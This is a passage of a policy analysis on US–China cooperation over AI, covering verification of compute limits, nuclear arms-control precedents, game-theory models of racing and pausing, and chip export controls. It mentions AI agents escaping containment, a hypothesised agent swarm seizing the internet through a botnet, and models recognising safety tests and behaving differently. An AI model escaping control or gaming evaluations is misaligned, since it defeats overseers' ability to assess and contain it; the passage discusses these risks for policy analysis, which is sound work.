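The chips themselves could make the fingerprints. Many already have "confidential computing", a feature that lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Britain's AISI has used it with Anthropic in a small trial of confidential safety tests. A Chinese evaluator could use it to run secret questions on an American model before release and learn only the score. But Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could break current versions. Even with a secure version, the score would be misleading if the model recognized the test and behaved differently.

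Chinese officials would also have to trust chips that American companies design. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed location tracking for chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

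Taps on the network cables avoid part of this problem because they are simpler devices that both sides could build and inspect together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record, at a single point, the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. This method does not help find undeclared chips.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that engineers might build and install such devices after only a few months of focused work. Progress has been slower than that. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo reports that it is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures. These are the developers' own accounts,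 and a single rack is much smaller than a site with 160,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between them. Text answers need very little bandwidth, perhaps half a megabyte per second for a pod. But in ordinary training, the pods have to exchange corrections to the whole model after every step, about 800 gigabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters. Through a connection limited to one megabyte per second, a single exchange would take nine days, and a run might need 100,000 of them.

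Some newer training methods exchange corrections only about once every 500 steps. With these methods, the same run would take about five years at that limit, and further compression could shorten it. Inspectors would therefore have to keep revising the limit. The limit also makes legitimate work with images and video harder.

### People

Large projects are also hard to hide because so many people work on them. If 200 employees know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 employees, it falls to 18%. These figures hold only if people decide independently, which is optimistic when a government has picked them for their loyalty.

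Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready, since they need no new technology. Harack and colleagues would not rely on them alone to verify an agreement. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret data centre could be charged with espionage, so a whistleblower programme would need a safe way to report and probably an offer of asylum. Interviews are also risky for the host, because an engineer who answers questions about a training run could reveal how the company trains its models.

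### What nuclear inspectors could count

Nuclear arms control began with objects large enough for satellites to see, such as the missile launchers limited by the 1972 agreement, and each superpower counted the other's silos from space. On-site inspections did not begin until the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. From 1988, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and Thiergart suggest similar checks at the gates of data centres to make sure no chips leave unrecorded.

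The methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests took decades to develop. The Pentagon started Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, in 1959. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. In 1988, scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured a blast there. The treaty entered into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed. If AI verification took that long, the models that first worried negotiators would be easy to reproduce by the time it was ready.

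Nuclear inspectors have also missed hidden sites. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared facilities. After discovering this in 1991, the agency developed an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would likewise catch mostly careless violators.

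AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that they are physical objects, few factories can make them, and large projects need a lot of them. A finished model is harder to inspect because it is software, and even one with 400 billion parameters fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching it being cut up, but they cannot confirm that a model's owner has deleted every copy. A check on training therefore has to catch a forbidden run before it finishes.

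A missile factory has one main product, but a data centre that could train a forbidden model may spend most of its time serving paying customers, so shutting it down as a precaution would be very expensive. Inspectors would have to enter private property that holds some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and the companies would have good reason to resist. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of nine every two years.

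### Agreements that need little checking

An agreement needs more checking when the honest side would lose more if the other cheated. A country that obeys a limit on training, for example, could fall behind a rival that secretly ignores it. Incident notices need less checking because a country that sends one gives up no capability, even if its rival fails to report its own escaped AI agents. The victim of an incident can also compare the notice with its own records.

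Exchanges of knowledge need even less checking. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries share information about emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. The side that receives a test can check whether it works on its own models. The sender might hold back its best methods, but the receiver would be no worse off.

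A promise to test open-weight models before release could be partly checked afterward. CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models and could repeat the agreed tests, though good results would not prove that the developer had run them before release. Chinese evaluators could check much less with closed American models. They could question the public versions, but the developer could recognize the evaluators and give them different answers, and they would not see the models the company uses internally.

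The two governments could also develop verification tools together before they have an agreement to verify. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could advance verification research that both trust. American and Chinese engineers could attach taps to a rack of old chips and take turns trying to hide a training run from each other. The experiment would show both sides how often the cheating worked while revealing little about either country's best models.

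## The arguments for and against a shared framework

Reliable checks would let the United States and China see whether an agreement on AI was holding, but they would still have to want an agreement. A public dispute over whether they should began in September 2026, when the head of a leading American AI company called on the industry to slow down and on the US government to seek China's cooperation. The frameworks under discussion range from a joint ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to an agreed pace of AI development across the whole field.

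### The call for an agreed pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems have begun to help build their own successors, which he thinks has made progress much faster since the summer. The Hugging Face break-in also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

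He proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well, but he does not want to halt training.

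Amodei's plan has four levels of coordination with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The third is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, which he models on the American–Soviet talks on limiting missiles. The highest is a full pause.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. A government could agree to that without accepting any limit on frontier AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, according to the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

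The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within two days. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a race for customers and investors' money leads to bad outcomes, but he does not want the industry to police itself, and he points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that race.

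Karpf's objection applies mainly to the second step, in which companies would set limits among themselves. A deal between governments would at least take that decision away from the companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits, which partly answers Karpf. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with a plan whose highest level is a full pause, unless he regards that level as a last resort.

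### Is the danger shared?

Supporters of a framework start from the claim that a loss of control would hurt both countries, whoever caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "public cost" because an uncontrolled system threatens both its developer and the developer's rival. A botnet that spread across the internet, for example, would disrupt hospitals in both countries. The scientists who met in London in April argued that criminals who use AI to attack networks are a shared problem too.

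The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation had some basis. In the same essay, Amodei backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

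Many Americans see a Chinese lead in AI as itself one of the main dangers. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, fears both that and escaped AI. An agreement could reduce the risk of escape, but it would not remove the fear of Chinese dominance and might make it worse. Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks this makes Amodei's wording a mistake even if his assessment is right, as he writes in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He would base talks on what everyone stands to lose, which he thinks may be easier to agree on than what each side stands to gain. He cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate, but concedes that it did not examine political leaders.

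Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be harmful. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked, and the Bletchley summit. Almost all of this is American or British, so it is weak evidence of what Xi and his advisers believe. The Chinese standards committee's warning that people could lose control of AI is more relevant, but it appears in voluntary guidance, and Chinese officials in Geneva apparently found the subject abstract.

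More testing could settle much of this debate. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American agents, so an official in Beijing can still blame them on American carelessness. That explanation would fail if Chinese laboratories ran similar exercises on their own strongest models and the agents escaped. If the agents stayed contained, American officials would want to know why.

### A race between two countries

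The size of the danger also affects whether restraint makes sense. In an example with invented figures, two equally capable countries each decide whether to race towards a much more powerful AI system or hold back. A country that wins alone gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both hold back, they share the benefits, 50 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without a catastrophe it can also expect 50. A catastrophe, possible only if at least one country races, subtracts 100 from each country's payoff.

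One person might believe the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do. Another might believe the chances are 30% and 40%.

| What a country does | What the other does | Average result at 10% and 20% | Average result at 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 80 | 40 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Races | 20 | −10 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 | −30 |

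The 80 in the top row, for example, is a 90% chance of gaining 100 minus a 10% chance of losing 100.

At the lower risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if the other holds back, and 20 instead of −10 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 20, although both would get 50 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint would achieve nothing here, because each country would gain by breaking it. The countries would need some penalty for racing.

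At the higher risk, a country does better to hold back if the other does (50 rather than 40), but still does better to race if the other races (−10 rather than −30). On these figures, each country would now keep an agreement if it were more than two-thirds sure that the other would keep it.

The required confidence falls as the risk rises. In the next table, the risk is always assumed to be ten percentage points higher when both countries race.

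| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | How sure a country must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Racing pays even if it is certain |
| 26% | 36% | 92% |
| 30% | 40% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 85% | Holding back pays even if the other races |

Whether reassurance can work therefore depends on how large the governments believe the risk is. Inspections and regular meetings might raise a government's confidence from 50% to 70%, which is enough if it puts the risk at 30% but not if it puts the risk at 10%. If Washington believes the lower figure and Beijing the higher one, Washington will race regardless, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too, even though it considers the race reckless.

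This is a good reason to exchange test results and incident reports before negotiating any limits. But good news about safety from the exchange might persuade a cautious government that racing is worth the risk.

How much the winner gains matters as much as the risk. If the winner got 60 and the loser 40, a country would do better by holding back at the lower risk, whatever the other country did. Leaders who believe the winner takes everything have the strongest reason to race, and Trump and Bessent talk as though they believe it. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", The New Indian Express reports.

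Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed version in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be. A country that pauses stays in the contest but moves more slowly. Their formulas give three outcomes for two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest where small differences in ability matter a lot. Both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, both will pause if they trust each other. Above that, each pauses regardless.

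Both models treat each country as a single player, although companies and elections affect what governments do, and they allow only two choices in a single round. In the invented example, restraint removes all risk, which is too optimistic while existing AI models can escape and criminals can misuse them.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. There is a risk whenever the best AI model is ahead of that knowledge, even during a pause. The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder when firms can hide new AI models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. The model describes profit-seeking companies, and Fudenberg and Koh say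 only that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### A lead instead of an agreement

Opponents of a deal often say that the United States would be safer if it stayed ahead. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules. It wants the United States and its allies to decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". A comfortable lead also gives a country time to stop and fix a dangerous model.

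The current US lead is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. China's best models trailed by about four to seven months during 2026. If the United States slowed down while China kept its pace, China would catch up once the total delay equalled the lead. If the United States moved at half speed, for example, a six-month lead would last a year and provide six months of extra time. The United States would therefore need either a much longer lead or Chinese restraint to get the time Amodei wants.

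Amodei asks for both, which The New Indian Express calls an unresolved tension. The two aims are compatible if chip controls first lengthen the American lead and the United States then uses some of that extra time for safety work. Slowing down might also reduce the lead by less than the arithmetic suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer advances to learn from.

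Whether a longer American lead makes China more willing to hold back depends on what China would get for doing so. In the invented example at the higher risk, suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning if both race. If the United States races, China would then get −34 by racing too and −30 by holding back, so it would hold back. The United States would do best to hold back too. This result depends on China still getting 50 when both hold back.

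In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country behind is harder to persuade to join a mutual pause. It can expect very little from one, because the leader will probably still win. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning at equal effort, the other country joins only when a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, rather than 1.6 times. An American lead could support an agreement, but probably only if Washington offered China a real share of the benefits.

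Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much a lead is worth. He agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States could control an AI system powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. This last question is the hardest for supporters of a race, because a technology as decisive as they expect would also be more dangerous to build in a hurry.

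A third position relies on the threat of sabotage rather than on a lead or trust. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to dominate the world through AI. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and end with the bombing of data centres. In the invented example at the lower risk, racing alone has an expected value of 80. If the rival had more than a 37.5% chance of stopping the racing country and leaving it with nothing, holding back would have a higher expected value.

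The threat of a strike works only if each side can see that the other is racing. A mistaken strike could start a war, and investigators already struggle to tell an AI accident from an attack. The two governments would therefore have more to discuss under this kind of deterrence, starting with which activities would provoke a strike.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, but still sees value in dialogue. Talks alone seem to pose little risk to the United States. An exchange about past incidents would not teach Chinese engineers how to train a better model. Washington could lose some of its lead if it delayed chip controls to keep the talks going, but it tightened them in November anyway. A binding limit on training would be a much bigger risk if China could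 secretly ignore it.

Researchers can measure how long the lead is and whether it is growing, but not what a decisive lead would let a country do, since no country has ever had one.

### Would either side keep its word?

American sceptics can point to China's record on past agreements. In 2015, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported fewer Chinese break-ins the following year, although the decline had begun before the agreement. In 2018, a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was breaking its promise. China also bought only about 58% of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021 under its trade deal with Trump, though the pandemic was partly to blame.

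China has done better on some of its recent commitments. On 24 November 2026, it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, helping to meet a pledge from the May summit, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. This record is only modest evidence that China would keep an AI agreement, because secret training runs are much harder to count than jets or shipments of metal.

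China has reasons to doubt Washington too. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its main commitments. On AI, it sponsored a UN resolution and then, less than two years later, opposed the UN's scientific panel.

American chip policy has been even less predictable. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, had advised companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS restricted the practice in November 2026. BIS now maintains that the prohibition on renting computing power to Chinese companies dates from 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New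 Toaster* (2026). It could therefore consider years of a data centre's business illegal even if the operator followed the earlier advice.

WilmerHale sees signs of a split within the American government because the Commerce Department published a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, made a similar point in milder terms in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. He said Beijing recognizes that different American agencies have "different practices" and is showing some patience while Washington decides what it wants.

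Washington can reply that changing its export rules does not break a promise to China, but China's commerce ministry says the November rule departs from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not say which promise it meant, and the September texts on AI contain no commitment about chips. The leaders may have reached a private understanding, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone broke it, which is a strong argument for writing down even modest commitments.

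A written agreement would not bind the next American president unless it became law or a treaty, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Better verification would help detect cheating, but it would not stop a government from openly withdrawing. This is another reason to start with incident notices, which leave neither country worse off if the other withdraws.

Neither country has accepted a limit on frontier AI, so past behaviour can't settle whether either would honour one. Whether they keep smaller promises would be better evidence. The two governments promised to hold a round of their dialogue in November, but by early December neither had confirmed that it took place.

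### Chip controls: leverage or obstacle?

The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing controls by using data centres in other countries.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group and can also cover chips already installed abroad. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote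 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

With 750 H100s, a company could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at the usual efficiency. That is about 70% of what DeepSeek needed to train V3 in 2024 and far too little for a frontier model in 2026.

A lot of computing power is at stake. According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The effect will depend on enforcement.

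But Washington allows some chip sales to China. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 but older than Nvidia's best chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. It is unclear how many H200s Chinese companies have received since then.

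American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. An independent review of the account records could establish whether the copying took place, but measuring how much it helped the Chinese developers would be harder.

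Copying complicates cooperation on testing, because an evaluator asks a model many difficult questions and records the answers, which is also how distillation starts. Chhabra (2025), who led the American delegation in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate that the company also refuses access to majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. A Chinese institute would therefore probably need a special arrangement to test Claude. A small, agreed set of questions would reveal much less than 16 million exchanges, so the two governments could manage this risk if they wanted to.

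On 17 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the chip rule "typical economic coercion" and an abuse of American law to control trade between other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban, though it could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but retained a "re-escalation switch", according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

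Supporters of export controls see restricting chips as the best way to keep China behind. Chhabra said that, of the factors Washington could control, access to chips was the most significant in closing the gap. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In his November essay, he calls for working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

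This is an argument for using controls to stay ahead, not as leverage. A control gives Washington bargaining power only if it is willing to relax the control in return for something, which Amodei and Bessent have both ruled out for now. China, by contrast, used its minerals ban as leverage. It restricted exports that American manufacturers needed, and suspended the restrictions when Washington made concessions on trade.

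Chinese officials and state media treat the controls as an obstacle. In an editorial on 12 November, China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. After the rule came out, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the planned AI dialogue. Chinese officials steered the Geneva talks towards chips. But Beijing agreed to the 2026 dialogue while strict controls were in place, and the November rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting.

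The New Indian Express makes a subtler objection, based on the model by Roussel and colleagues. In one of their scenarios, the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the trailing country races to overtake it. The newspaper argues that the race ends when the trailing country becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that taking away its chips does not help.

The formulas support this as a description of China's motives, because falling further behind gives it less reason to pause. But they also show that its chance of winning drops. If the leader pauses, a country that would otherwise have a 12% chance of winning can raise this to 38% by racing, while one that starts below 1% reaches only about 3%. If its winning carries a 15% risk of disaster, the overall chance of catastrophe is nearly 6% in the first case and under 0.5% in the second. Controls could therefore reduce the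 danger in this model even if they made China more determined to race.

If Washington wanted to trade access to computing power for safety testing, renting out chips would be better than exporting them. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, but nobody can easily recover an H200 from a data centre in China. Washington could let a Chinese developer rent more computing power than the present limit allows, provided the developer tested its open-weight models for hacking ability before releasing them. The rule that sets this limit would be fairly easy to change, since it is interim and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. However, a developer that was cut off would keep any model it had already trained.

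The next year should provide useful evidence about the controls. The 90-day grace period ends in February 2027. If the rule works, Chinese models should start to fall further behind later that year, although new Chinese chips or better training methods could hide the effect. It will be harder to learn whether controls make Beijing more or less willing to negotiate, because too many other things affect that decision.

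### A deal for two

Two countries can usually reach an agreement more easily than 193 can. Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder, and the United States and China have trained nearly all the leading models. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement between them could be a foundation for more. A first deal could cover incident notices or the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, which hardly any government would oppose.

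Critics worry that the United States and China would serve their own interests and that other countries would bear the consequences, which is the main argument for working through the UN instead.

A shared framework could affect other countries much as the November chip rule does. To stop chips from reaching China, the United States now requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington may also penalize countries that tolerate evasion. The United States imposed this rule alone, but a US–China deal to limit large training runs would need similar controls in the same places.

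Those countries would then have some bargaining power. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which is the kind of information inspectors would want. A bilateral deal could offer Malaysia a say in the rules, or at least reliable access to computing power, in return for sharing this information.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows the appeal and the drawback of a narrow deal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. They opened the treaty to all countries, and more than 100 eventually joined. China was one of the countries that refused. It denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the great powers' nuclear monopoly,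 and 14 months later it tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere.
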